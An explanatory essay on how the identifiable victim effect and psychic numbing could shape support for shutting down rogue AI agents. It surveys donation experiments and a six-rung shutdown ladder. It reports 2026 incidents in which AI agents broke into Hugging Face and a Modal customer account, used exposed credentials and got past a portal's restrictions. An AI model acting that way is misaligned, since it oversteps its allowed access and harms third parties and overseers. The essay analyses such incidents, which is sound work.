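# The identifiable victim effect and its bearing on shutting down rogue AI agents

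## Identified and statistical victims in a shutdown decision

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more sympathy and help to a particular, known person than to people known only as a number. Psychologists and economists have studied it mainly in charitable giving and in public spending on health and safety. It may also affect how people react when a company or a government tries to stop a rogue AI agent. A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts through computers or accounts outside the control of the people responsible for it. Stopping one can cut off service to customers who did nothing wrong.

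Suppose a cloud provider (a firm that rents out computing over the internet) discovers on a Friday evening that a rogue agent is using 400 of its accounts. The agent opened most of them itself, but twelve belong to ordinary customers whose access keys it obtained. Separating the customers' accounts from the agent's would take days, so the provider suspends all 400. One of the twelve runs the order page of a small bakery. The bakery takes no orders on Saturday, and by the afternoon its owner is telling a local reporter about it. The agent had been stealing payment details from other firms and would have reached perhaps a hundred more over the weekend, but nobody will ever find out which ones.

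The suspension is a shutdown, which here means any measure that cuts an agent off from accounts, servers, networks or power. The bakery is a bystander, a person or firm that loses service in a shutdown without having caused the problem. The hundred firms are prevented victims, meaning they would have been harmed without the shutdown.

### Schelling's distinction

The economist Thomas Schelling described the difference between identified and statistical victims in a 1968 essay on the value of saving lives, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) reprints the passage. Schelling imagines a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, and he predicts that people will swamp the post office with small change to save her. He then imagines a report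 that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will decline and preventable deaths will rise by a barely perceptible amount, and writes that "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks."

The girl is an identified victim, meaning a particular person who people already know will suffer the harm, or whom events have already singled out to suffer it. An identified victim doesn't need a name or a picture, and Schelling's girl has neither. A statistical victim is a person who counts only as part of a number or a probability of harm. The patients who would die in Massachusetts without the tax are real people with names and families, but patients die in hospitals every year anyway, and no one could tell which deaths the tax would have prevented. The hundred firms are also statistical victims.

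To illustrate the difference between identified and statistical victims, Econlib says that communities often spend millions of dollars to rescue a trapped miner but balk at spending $200,000 on a highway guardrail that would save one life a year on average.

The standard real example of an identifiable victim is Jessica McClure, who fell into an abandoned well in her aunt's back yard in Midland, Texas, on 14 October 1987, when she was eighteen months old. The well was eight inches wide and 22 feet deep, and rescuers needed 58 hours to free her. Time counts the rescue among the biggest media events in US history. Strangers sent more than $700,000, according to Jenni and Loewenstein, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2011) put the resulting trust fund at up to $800,000 when McClure turned 25. The rescue was carried out without regard to cost. Jenni and Loewenstein remark that similar resources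 could have saved hundreds of lives if spent on preventive health care for children.

The money came in during the months after the rescue, so the donors can't have been paying to improve McClure's chances of getting out of the well. The case is also only an illustration, because McClure was very young, blameless, on live television and almost certain to die without help, and any of these could have prompted the gifts. Jenni and Loewenstein warn that identified and statistical victims usually differ in several ways at once, and later experiments have tried to separate these differences.

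Scholars disagree about whether the preference is a mistake. According to Econlib, Schelling saw nothing economically irrational in it, because running a small risk on the road oneself is different from abandoning a known person in distress. Jenni and Loewenstein cite the philosophers Douglas MacLean, who complains that rescues of identified people "defy economic or even risk-minimizing sense", and Allan Gibbard, who thinks it immoral not to act when identifiable lives can be saved. Whoever is right, a provider that gets an angry call from a bakery still has to deal with the reaction.

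### From rescue to shutdown

Sympathy for the identified victim favoured doing more in Midland, but it favours doing less in a shutdown, because there the action harms the identified victim. This difference is large, so findings about donations may not apply to shutdown decisions.

Jenni and Loewenstein mention one policy that, like a shutdown, hurt some people to benefit others. In the debates over the North American Free Trade Agreement, opponents could point to specific people who would lose their jobs, whereas supporters could offer only additional "statistical" jobs. Congress still approved the agreement in 1993, so identifiable losers are not enough on their own to defeat such a policy.

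On Friday evening, the provider knows only that some of the 400 accounts probably belong to real customers, so the bakery and the other bystanders are as statistical as the firms the agent has yet to rob. The bakery becomes an identified victim on Saturday, when its order page fails. If the shutdown works, the firms it protects are never identified. If the identifiable victim effect operates here at all, it should therefore appear less as reluctance to order a shutdown than as pressure to undo one. A provider that looks up its customers first, or remembers a business harmed by a previous shutdown, would feel some of that pressure earlier.

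### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. By 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported this figure alongside a string of breaches that had worried the industry. OpenAI cautioned that a notice does not mean that an agent compromised anything or saw private information, as Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* ranks the July intrusion as the most severe the company has found.

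Some of these agents were working through other people's accounts. The OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) records that the agent also got into a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud computing firm, although Modal's core platform stayed intact. Suspending that account would have stopped the agent there, but it would also have locked out the customer. Zahn lists the use of exposed credentials among the five kinds of activity that OpenAI has found. Fortune (2026) describes agents whose queries left one user's access key in a public log at Vanderbilt University, and revoking a key like that also cuts off its owner.

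People affected by an agent can also become identifiable, but only after it has reached them. Fortune mentions a chemistry wiki, built by a high school teacher, on which agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) describes an agent that got past the restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June. People who were spared harm are much harder to identify. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, Hugging Face locked the last of the agents out on 13 July, and the attack did no major damage to its customers. The lockout may have protected some of those customers from serious harm, but they have no way of knowing whether it did.

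### The measures and the people they affect

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system on a six-rung ladder. They also name the organisations that would have to act on each rung. The first two columns below follow their ladder, and the other two are inferences from what each measure disconnects.

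| Measure | Who acts | Who would lose service | Who would be safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | Nobody | Nobody, until someone acts on the findings |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection or revoking of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | Owners of the accounts and keys in use, and their customers | People and firms within reach of those accounts |
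| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Everyone who uses that model, directly or through another product | Anyone whom the agent could harm while it runs on the developer's systems |
| 4. Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | Every tenant of the building, including those with no connection to AI | Anyone whom the agent could harm from machines in that building |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, operator of the shared data centre | The same tenants, and possibly others who depend on the same links | Anyone whom the agent could reach over the network |
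| 6. Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | All users of the facility, and its neighbours if the utility cannot isolate the building | The people a facility shutdown would protect, once milder measures have failed |

Colgan and colleagues call cutting the power the least precise and costliest of the six methods. The number of bystanders generally rises toward the bottom of the table, but how easily people can identify one of them is a separate matter. A provider that revokes credentials has a customer record for each account, and the bakery gets a suspension notice addressed to it. When a developer switches off a whole model, the losses may be spread over a great many users, with most losing little. An identified victim then appears only if one user's story becomes widely known, such as that of a clinic that can't open its patient files.

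Such cases become more likely as more services depend on AI. In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, points out that cutting off an AI system's computing power would also stop legitimate functions. He calls the costs and drawbacks "enormous". According to the article, businesses, public administrations and healthcare institutions are among those whose services could suffer.

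The last column changes much less. On nearly every rung it describes people by what the agent might have done to them. Colgan and colleagues describe a near exception, in which a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. Closing the data centre would cut off its other tenants, but by then investigators might have a partial list of the organisations the agent had entered. A hospital on that list is more definite than a probability, though the patient who would have missed treatment is still unknown. A government seeking support for a shutdown would probably do well to talk about the hospital.

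### What resistance can lead to, and the prediction

A provider can ignore the complaints or give way in one of three ways. It can exempt one account holder, for example by restoring the bakery's account while the other 399 stay suspended. It can revise the procedure, for instance by promising to call paying customers before suspending them. Or it can abandon the measure and restore all 400 accounts.

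These outcomes differ greatly for the prevented victims. An exemption does them almost no harm if the provider first makes sure that the agent can no longer use the bakery's account. A revision may leave this weekend's suspension in place but slow down the next one, which would harm people nobody is thinking about yet. Abandonment leaves the hundred firms exposed to the agent. A quiet change to the rules is therefore a bigger problem than widespread public sympathy that only gets one account restored.

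The prediction to be tested is that identified bystanders harmed by a shutdown will arouse more opposition to it than the unidentified people it protects will arouse support. The test has to hold the loss per victim constant, because people would react differently to a bakery losing its livelihood than to a firm losing an hour's work even if both were identified.

Whether opposition to a shutdown exceeds support depends partly on how much more onlookers care about identified victims. Let *w* be the weight they give to one identified bystander, where one prevented victim with the same loss counts as 1. With *b* identified bystanders and *v* prevented victims, opposition exceeds support when *bw* > *v*, or *w* > *v*/*b*. If the numbers are equal, any *w* above 1 is enough, which is the weak form of the effect. The strong form, in which people put fewer identified victims ahead of more statistical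 ones, requires a larger *w*. If all twelve customers are identified and the shutdown protects a hundred firms, *w* has to exceed about 8.3. If the newspaper identifies only the bakery, the other eleven customers count as 1 each, and the bakery's weight has to exceed 89. This assumes that concern adds up person by person, which is doubtful for groups of victims, but it gives an idea of how strong the effect must be before it could turn people against a shutdown that protects many more than it hurts.

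Lopsided protest after a real suspension would not by itself confirm the prediction. The bakery's owner would complain about losing a day's income, and the hundred firms would keep quiet because they wouldn't know they had been at risk. This would happen even if every onlooker weighed all victims equally. The trade agreement has the same problem, since workers who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to organise and people who might one day be hired do not. Better evidence would come from people with nothing at stake who hear about both groups and still side with the bakery.

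## What makes a victim identified

The bakery differs from the hundred firms in several ways. Its owner has a face and a story, its lost orders are known rather than estimated, and readers of the local paper are thinking only about that business. Any of these differences could lead onlookers to side with it. Jenni and Loewenstein listed four such differences between identified and statistical victims and tried to test each one separately. A provider has a practical reason to care which ones matter, because it can change only some of them.

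### Four possible causes

Vividness is the obvious candidate. People respond more strongly to a concrete case than to statistics, and news coverage of an identified victim shows pictures, worried relatives and events as they unfold. The bakery becomes vivid in this way on Saturday afternoon, when the reporter calls.

Certainty is another difference between identified and statistical victims. An identified victim will usually suffer the harm unless somebody acts, while harm to statistical victims is only probable. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people give extra weight to certain outcomes and would often rather gamble than accept a sure loss. Most people prefer an even chance of losing $100 or nothing to a certain loss of $50, although the expected loss is the same. If they treat lives in the same way, ten certain deaths will seem worse than a danger that kills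 ten people on average. The bakery has certainly lost its Saturday orders, while the figure of a hundred firms is a forecast, and the true number might have been forty or two hundred.

Jenni and Loewenstein also consider timing. People usually judge an identified victim's case after the event that created the danger (*ex post*), and a statistical victim's case before it (*ex ante*). After the event, it is harder to weigh losses calmly and easier to ask who is to blame. A provider that compared expected losses beforehand now has to answer for an actual one.

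That leaves the victims' share of the reference group, which is the population among which people count them. If 120 people are likely to die in plane crashes this year, they are 120 of the millions who fly. After a crash that kills all 120 people on board, the victims are 120 out of 120. An identified victim is a reference group of one, so without help the whole group is lost. The hundred firms, by contrast, are a hundred out of all the firms that the agent could have reached over the internet.

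These four causes are linked. A victim who is certain to suffer harm automatically makes up the whole of his or her reference group, but a whole group can be at risk without any member being certain to suffer harm. Everyone in a town, for example, might be susceptible to a disease that rarely kills. No experiment can therefore vary all four causes freely, but Jenni and Loewenstein used short written scenarios to vary one while holding the other three constant.

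### What the tests supported

In their first study, 86 people rated how important it was to deal with each risk, with the matching scenarios scattered among other questions. Another 41 people saw the matching scenarios together and chose between them. For most pairs, the most common answer was "equally important", so the results below come from the minority who had a preference.

| Cause | The two scenarios | Raters who put each one higher | People who chose each one side by side |
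|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | A young secretary hurt in a car crash / an anonymous crash victim | 8 / 13 | 4 / 1 |
| Certainty | Contaminated yogurt that will kill ten people / an allergy expected to kill about ten | 26 / 6 | 11 / 8 |
| Timing | Finding a person after exposure to a pesticide / before it | 12 / 24 | 7 / 9 |
| Reference group | Saving all 25 people who die at one road interchange / 25 of 50,000 who die on US roads | 44 / 13 | 21 / 3 |

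Only the reference group made a reliable difference in both conditions. The preference for certain victims largely disappeared when people saw the two cases together, which suggests that they wouldn't defend it on reflection. Timing had the opposite effect to the one the theory predicted, because the raters thought prevention more important than rescue. Jenni and Loewenstein point out that this may be because there was an easy remedy, which was not to spray the field.

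In a second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport, Jenni and Loewenstein first checked that the four differences have an effect when they occur together. Participants imagined running a hospital and turning down a measure with a 0.1% chance of saving a child. They felt more responsible if the child was already in the hospital with lead poisoning than if a screening programme might have caught the case. When Jenni and Loewenstein tested the causes separately, only the reference group came close to having an effect. Participants gave a pedestrian overpass that would save two lives a year a higher priority when those two were half of the four deaths at the intersection than when they were two of 1,700 across Pennsylvania, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold of significance. They nevertheless concluded that the identifiable victim effect might be only a reference-group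 effect.

That conclusion looks weaker now than it did in 1997. Jenni and Loewenstein acknowledge that a programme that saves 25 people out of 25 may seem more effective or more believable. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, reported that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000. But Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, made five attempts to replicate two of those experiments, with 4,799 people in all, and only two attempts reproduced the preference. In the other three, people preferred to save the smaller proportion.

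The choice of reference group is also largely a matter of description. Jenni and Loewenstein compare ten people with an undetectable sensitivity to a flu vaccine, who will die if they receive it, with ten random people whom the same vaccine will kill. It is hard to see why belonging to a small "sensitive" group should make the first ten count for more. The bakery can likewise be described as one business out of one, one of the twelve customers the suspension locked out, or one of the provider's perhaps 50,000 customers, and its loss that Saturday is the same under each description. A provider that announces it has locked out 0.02% of its customers is choosing the largest of these groups, while the reporter chooses the smallest.

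### Fixing the victim without describing anyone

Any detail about a victim can attract sympathy for its own sake. If people give more to a seven-year-old girl than to a statistic, they may just be responding to her age and sex. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) avoided this problem by telling donors nothing about the recipient and varying only whether the recipient had already been chosen, by chance or by somebody's decision. They call a victim who has already been chosen "determined".

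Their laboratory experiment used 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who came in groups of ten. Each student received a number and $10 in tokens, and half then drew a card that made them hand the tokens back. Those who kept their money could give any part of it to one of the losers. In one condition they drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and in the other they drew it immediately afterwards. The number revealed nothing about the loser, and no one learned whom they had been paired with. Students gave $3.42 on average when they had already drawn the number and $2.12 when they had not. The share who gave anything was almost the same in the two conditions, but 46% gave at least half of their money when they drew the number first, compared with 19% when they drew it afterwards.

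The second experiment took place in shopping centres, the airport and other public places around Pittsburgh. The researchers paid 234 people $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey and then handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for poor families. The letter described four families on the waiting list. Half the letters said the charity had already chosen which family would get the next house, and the other half said it would choose later. Neither version revealed which family it was. People gave $2.93 on average when the family had already been chosen and $2.33 when it had not. This time, people were also more likely to give something if the family had already been chosen, 69.5% against 56.9%.

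The difference in the field experiment only just reached significance, but both studies were unusually well controlled. The recipient came from the same small group in both conditions, a few losers in one study and four families in the other, so the reference group can't explain the result. Vividness can't explain it either, because donors had identical information. Small and Loewenstein also tested whether a charity that had already picked a family seemed more trustworthy, or its family more needy, by showing the letters to another 42 students. The students judged the two versions alike on both points.

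The effect of determination here is compatible with Jenni and Loewenstein's finding that timing made no difference, because their timing scenarios changed when the danger struck but kept the same victim. In one version, a hiker with a route on file at the ranger station was going to drink from a poisoned spring tomorrow. In the other, the same hiker might have drunk from it yesterday. Together, the two papers suggest that people care whether there is a definite victim, and much less whether the harm has already begun.

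It is not known why people care whether a victim has already been chosen. Small and Loewenstein suspected that a definite person is easier to imagine and so arouses more sympathy. However, the 42 students reported no more sympathy, imagination or sense of responsibility for the family already chosen. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the request was hypothetical and none of their own money was at stake. Small and Loewenstein also suggest that a victim who has already been chosen may give people a clearer reason to act.

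### What names, photographs and stories add

The evidence is mixed on whether a name and a photograph raise gifts more than a bare number does. After the secretary in the car crash failed to attract extra concern, Jenni and Loewenstein wrote a realistic news story for their second study, about a person trapped in a parking garage after an earthquake. Some readers learned only that the survivor was a man or a woman, others read about the survivor's job and family, and others also saw a photograph. To avoid relying on one appealing character, the researchers described eight different victims. They asked how strongly readers would support closing a nearby highway, which would make the rescue slightly safer and add an hour and a half to the average commute. Neither the description nor the photograph had a consistent effect. Readers said they cared least about the victims whose photographs they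 saw, though the differences were small enough to be chance.

Experiments with money have had mixed results. *Gamble for the needy! Does identifiability enhance donation?* cites studies in which people shared more with another player when they saw that player's picture or learned a name. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, found no such increase when they paid 168 people in Oregon $14 each and invited them to give some of it to a child in Africa. Half the participants saw the child's name, age and photograph, and the rest read only about "a child". Among those who read no further statistics, the average gift was $2.76 to the named child and $3.26 to the unnamed one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because everyone read about a single child, this comes close to testing what a name and a face add when there is already a specific person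 to help.

They did give participants a more coherent mental image of the child, rated 3.35 on a seven-point scale for the named child compared with 2.74. In an earlier study by Dickert and colleagues with hypothetical gifts, clearer images went with more sympathy, and more sympathy with larger promised amounts. With real money, more sympathy did not go with larger amounts. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports a similar gap between feeling and giving. A child's picture, with or without a description, raised emotion but not willingness to donate. Compared with a description of the hospital's work, a letter from the parents of a child with cancer raised emotion but lowered willingness to donate. In a shutdown, a newspaper story may likewise make many readers feel sorry for the baker but leave most of them unwilling to act.

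Identifying details seem to help most when the victim is far away. In *How far is the suffering?*, Kogut, Ritov and colleagues (2018) studied psychological distance, which is how remote another person feels, spatially or socially. They gave 214 Israeli students ten shekels each and told them about a seriously ill student who needed expensive medicine. The patient was from the participant's own department, the same university or only the same country. Some participants also learned the patient's initials.

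| The patient came from the same | Average gift without initials | Average gift with initials |
|---|---|---|
| Department | 8.18 shekels | 7.88 shekels |
| University | 7.46 shekels | 7.89 shekels |
| Country | 5.78 shekels | 8.60 shekels |

Gifts to the patient without initials fell as distance grew, but gifts to the patient with initials did not. Two letters reveal very little about a person, so a more vivid picture of the patient probably doesn't explain the difference. Kogut and colleagues found the same pattern in a study of hypothetical gifts to a sick child, and again when they asked Italians about survivors of the 2016 earthquake. The evidence isn't strong. With real money, the difference between the two conditions was significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. In the earthquake study, the pattern held for how distant people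 felt, but not for their actual distance in kilometres.

If the pattern is real, the bakery's neighbours will sympathise whether or not the newspaper prints the owner's name, and the name will matter mainly to readers in other cities. The hundred firms are unidentified and, to most readers, distant, the combination that drew the smallest gifts from the Israeli students.

### Why statistics can lower giving

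The best-known comparison of a named victim with statistics is in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). The researchers paid 159 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to complete a survey, then gave each person one of three versions of a request from the charity Save the Children. The first showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger, and said that any donation would go to her. The second gave only figures, such as three million children short of food in Malawi and 11 million people in need of food aid in Ethiopia. The third combined Rokia's story with the figures.

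People gave $2.38 on average to Rokia, $1.14 in response to the figures, and $1.43 when they saw both. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed attempt to reproduce the study. The gap between $2.38 and $1.14 is weak evidence about identification itself, because the two requests differed in almost every respect. One concerned a single child with a face, a name and an age, and the other concerned millions of people of all ages in other countries. The fall from $2.38 to $1.43 is more informative because both groups read the same story about the same girl, and adding the figures reduced the average donation by about 40%.

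Small and colleagues explain this by a conflict between two ways of thinking. Rokia's story produces a quick emotional response, and people give because of it. Figures prompt them to calculate and compare, which weakens the influence of that emotion without creating any for the millions. The rival explanation is that a donor who has just read about 11 million hungry people may feel that a dollar for Rokia changes nothing, even though it would help her as much as before. This is the reference-group effect again, since the figures turn Rokia from one out of one into one out of millions. The comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations, but a further experiment in the same paper, which put some donors in a calculating frame of mind, favours the first.

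Dickert and colleagues found some support for the drop-in-the-bucket explanation. They told half of their participants that the child was one of 20,000 in the same region. Those participants thought a gift would do slightly less good, and people who expected a gift to do less good gave less and expected less regret if they gave nothing. But the added statistics had no detectable effect on gifts overall, so this mechanism is weak at best.

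A more recent experiment complicates the idea that figures reduce giving by dampening emotion. Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026), in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, showed 460 people a video of about five and a half minutes on hunger and displacement in Somalia and let them donate from a $2 bonus. A video with photographs and stories of individuals raised $1.02 per person, one with charts and figures raised $0.86, and one split evenly between stories and figures raised $0.75. Only the difference between the story video and the mixed video was statistically reliable. People who watched the mixed video were not reliably less upset than those who watched the stories, and most of the gap in donations remained after the researchers controlled for how upset people felt. Because the videos were the same length, the mixed one also contained only half as much about individuals, so some of the drop may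 be due to missing stories rather than added figures.

The statistics in all these experiments described more people in the same trouble as the victim. The equivalent in a suspension would be a report that the bakery is one of twelve locked-out customers, or one of thousands after a larger shutdown. On this evidence, such a report might reduce sympathy for the baker. None of these experiments shows how people would respond to reading about the firms that the suspension protected, whose interests conflict with the bakery's.

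### When a suspension fixes its victims

On Friday evening the provider doesn't yet know about the bakery, but the bakery already differs, in the sense that Small and Loewenstein tested, from the firms that the agent has yet to rob. Once the provider has drawn up its list of 400 accounts, the twelve customers on it are determined, and looking up the records only reveals who they are. The provider is in much the same position as a donor who knew that Habitat had chosen one of four families but not which one.

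Some of the effect could therefore begin before anyone has identified the bakery, while the provider is still deciding whether to press the button. It is uncertain how much, because a Habitat donor knew that exactly one family would benefit, while the provider may not know whether the list contains twelve customers or none. A rule adopted months earlier, to suspend any account that a rogue agent uses, would have no determined victims when adopted. If determination matters as much for losses as it seems to for gifts, people should accept the rule more easily than the list it later produces.

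Nothing comparable happens to the prevented victims. Jenni and Loewenstein cite the economist Kip Viscusi, who argued that if we value identified victims more, we should rethink how we value statistical ones, because all victims are eventually identified. That is true of the people a policy fails to save, such as Schelling's hospital patients. But a firm the agent never reached has suffered nothing that anyone could record. Which hundred firms the agent would have robbed may have depended on passwords it hadn't yet guessed and servers it hadn't yet found. If so, there was never a definite set of a hundred firms to identify.

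The exception would be an agent that leaves a plan behind. If investigators recovered a queue of the thirty firms it was about to attack, those firms would be nearly as determined as the customers on the provider's list, and the provider could tell each firm that it was in the queue.

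## One victim compared with many

In several experiments on charitable giving, people gave less to a group of identified children than to a single child. Psychologists call this the singularity effect, the tendency to help one victim more than a group with the same need. If the provider recovers the agent's queue and publishes the names of all thirty firms on it, those firms may therefore not attract more sympathy than one bakery would.

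### One sick child or eight

*The "Identified Victim" Effect* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) reports the best-known experiments on the singularity effect. Students at the Hebrew University read about either one child or eight children whose lives depended on an expensive new drug. The sum needed was 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in both cases. Either all eight children would get the drug or none would, which kept the share of victims saved constant.

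In the first study, 247 students each read one version and wrote how much they would give. Kogut and Ritov cut the pictures of single children out of a group portrait of all eight, so the study compared the same children alone and together.

| What the students learned | Average pledge for one child (shekels) | Average pledge for eight children (shekels) |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
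| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

The full set of details raised the average pledge for one child from 47 to 84 shekels, but the details made no reliable difference to the pledges for eight children. Students who learned no details pledged about as much for one child as for eight, and students reliably favoured the single child only when the details included a picture. The data are noisy, though. Students who learned only the child's age pledged less than those who learned nothing, for no obvious reason, and a name without a picture had no reliable effect.

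A second study, with 112 students, also asked about feelings. Students pledged 53 shekels for the identified child and 30 for the identified group. They reported more distress about the child (5.3 on a seven-point scale) than about the group (4.4), but about the same sympathy and compassion. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* records a failed attempt to replicate this study.

Kogut and Ritov then paid 78 students ten shekels each and invited them to give some of it to a charity for children with cancer. The average gift was 6.37 shekels for one identified child and 3.22 for the identified group. Split equally, the group's gift was 0.40 shekels per child, about a sixteenth of what the single child received. Each student saw only one of the appeals (separate evaluation). The preference for the single child disappeared in the companion paper, *The singularity effect of identified victims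 in separate and joint evaluations* (2005), when participants compared the single child and the group directly.

Kogut and Ritov point out that their victims were attractive young children from the students' own society, and they expected identification to have no effect for victims who arouse less emotion. A baker who has lost a day's orders would arouse much less emotion than a two-year-old with a fatal illness.

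### Why a group might get less

Kogut and Ritov's explanation draws on research into how people form impressions. People expect an individual to be a coherent unit, so they combine what they learn about someone into a single impression, which they do much less for a group. They also judge an individual faster and more confidently than a group, and remember more about the individual. A face and a name therefore add a lot to people's impression of one child but little to their impression of a group of eight.

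This might also explain why vivid details made no difference in Jenni and Loewenstein's experiments. Kogut and Ritov note that those participants considered several victims close together and may have responded to them as they would to a group. But Dickert and colleagues also found no benefit from a name and photograph, even though each of their participants read about only one child.

If coherence is what matters, a group that people see as a unit should attract as much help as one person. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues tested this in *Compassion Fade* (2014) by asking 131 Swedish students to make hypothetical donations. The students offered 31.8 kronor on average to one child, 25.9 to two unrelated children and 20.0 to eight. When the researchers described the children as a family and showed them in one photograph, the averages were 32.9 for two and 32.1 for eight.

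The study is small, with only about 26 students per version. Another weakness is that the students thought the family of eight needed help more than the eight unrelated children did, by 3.8 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. A poor household with eight children may simply look needier than eight children from different homes.

Readers already see a bakery as a unit, but a hundred firms scattered across the internet have nothing in common except that the agent targeted them. If the thirty firms in the queue were all the pharmacies in one town, the provider might do better to say that the agent was about to rob the town's pharmacies than to list all thirty names.

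### Psychic numbing and three curves

Psychic numbing means that people feel less for each victim, and sometimes less in total, as the number of victims grows. Robert Jay Lifton coined the term to describe how rescue workers at Hiroshima turned off their feelings in order to function. The psychologist Paul Slovic applied it to public indifference to genocide. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic (2007) argues that people help when they feel something, and that feeling depends on attention and mental images, which large numbers don't produce.

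Slovic compares several curves for the value people place on *n* lives. If every life counts equally, the curve is a straight line, and saving a hundred people is worth a hundred times as much as saving one.

The second curve is concave: it keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Slovic takes it from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities. The stronger a stimulus is, the harder it is to notice a small change in it. In some studies, perceived brightness grows with the square root of a light's intensity, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. If people respond to lives in the same way, saving 88 people will feel much the same as saving 87.

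On the third curve, total concern eventually falls. Slovic suggests that feeling may start to decline at the second victim. Västfjäll and colleagues also propose a version that rises for a while before it falls.

The values in the table below are illustrative, not measured. The concave curve is *v*(*n*) = *n*^0.5, the square root of *n*. The curve that rises and then falls is *n*^0.5 / (1 + *n*/500), which peaks at 500 victims. The exponent comes from research on brightness, and the peak is arbitrary.

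| Number of people | Linear | Concave | Rises, then falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 4.8 |

On the concave curve, 10,000 people receive more total concern than 100, but concern per person drops from 1 for a single victim to 0.1 in a group of 100 and 0.01 in a group of 10,000. On the last curve, 10,000 people receive less total concern than 100. If a government published a higher estimate of the number of people at risk from an agent, support for a shutdown would rise somewhat on the concave curve and fall somewhat on the last one.

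As evidence of numbing, Slovic cites an experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues. Participants said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. This supports a concave curve only indirectly, because the number at risk changed along with the number saved, and the larger number at risk could have produced the same shift. But participants didn't judge by proportion alone, since the median answers were 60% of those at risk in the first case and 34% in the second.

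### How early the decline starts, and how large it is

Västfjäll and colleagues tested whether people give less to two children than to one. They showed Swedish students a photograph and description of Rokia, the girl from the Save the Children appeal, or of a boy called Moussa, or of both. In a study of 208 students making hypothetical donations, the average was 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for the pair. When 168 students could give away part of the 70 kronor they had just earned, the averages were closer, at 24.5 and 21.5 kronor, and the difference was significant only in a one-tailed test.

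In another study, 107 students decided how much to give to one, two and eight children in turn, and one of their decisions determined a real donation. Average donations fell from 24.9 kronor for one child to 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. Facial sensors recorded a sharp drop in the activity of a smiling muscle between one child and two, and this activity predicted donations best when there was only one child. Activity in the frowning muscle did not change reliably. Västfjäll and colleagues conclude that people give less to groups because helping them feels less good. The average donation fell by only about 14% between one child and eight, which is closer to indifference to the number of children than to a collapse in giving.

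They also ran one experiment about deaths that a decision might cause, which is closer to a shutdown than a donation is. They asked 559 students at the University of Oregon to choose between two responses to a leaking train full of toxic chemicals. The first would kill either 40 or 60 people, with equal probability. The second was equally likely to kill 150 people or nobody. About half the students chose the second. In another version, the second response would kill either 150 people or one, a chemical engineer called John Davis, whose portrait the students saw. In that version 34% chose it, although its expected deaths had risen only from 75 to 75.5. The share was 33% with two named engineers and 40% with three.

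Adding Davis introduced an identified victim, but it also removed the chance that nobody would die, which many students had said attracted them. Either change could explain the drop to 34%, and the experiment can't separate them because no version included one unnamed death. The rise from 33% to 40% fits numbing, but it was small enough to be random variation.

The meta-analysis *Helping one or helping many?* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019) combined 41 studies with 13,259 participants and found that larger groups of victims received less help. The correlation between group size and helping was small, at −0.11, according to *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* (Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, 2022). If half the participants read about one victim and half about a group, and willingness to help follows a bell curve, a random person from the first half would be more willing to help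 than a random person from the second about 56% of the time. If group size made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

Butts and colleagues also found that as the group grew, people expected to feel less good about helping (a correlation of −0.12) and thought their help would achieve less (−0.21), but their empathic concern did not fall significantly. This agrees with Kogut and Ritov, in whose study students reported as much sympathy for eight children as for one. People may therefore care roughly as much about the hundred firms as about the bakery, but feel they can do less for them.

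Saeri and colleagues report that the decline was weaker for certain and severe problems, such as famine, than for uncertain and minor ones, such as a lack of schoolbooks. Prevented harm is always uncertain, because it never happens. If the same pattern holds outside charity, numbing should be stronger for the hundred firms than for a hundred businesses that have already lost service.

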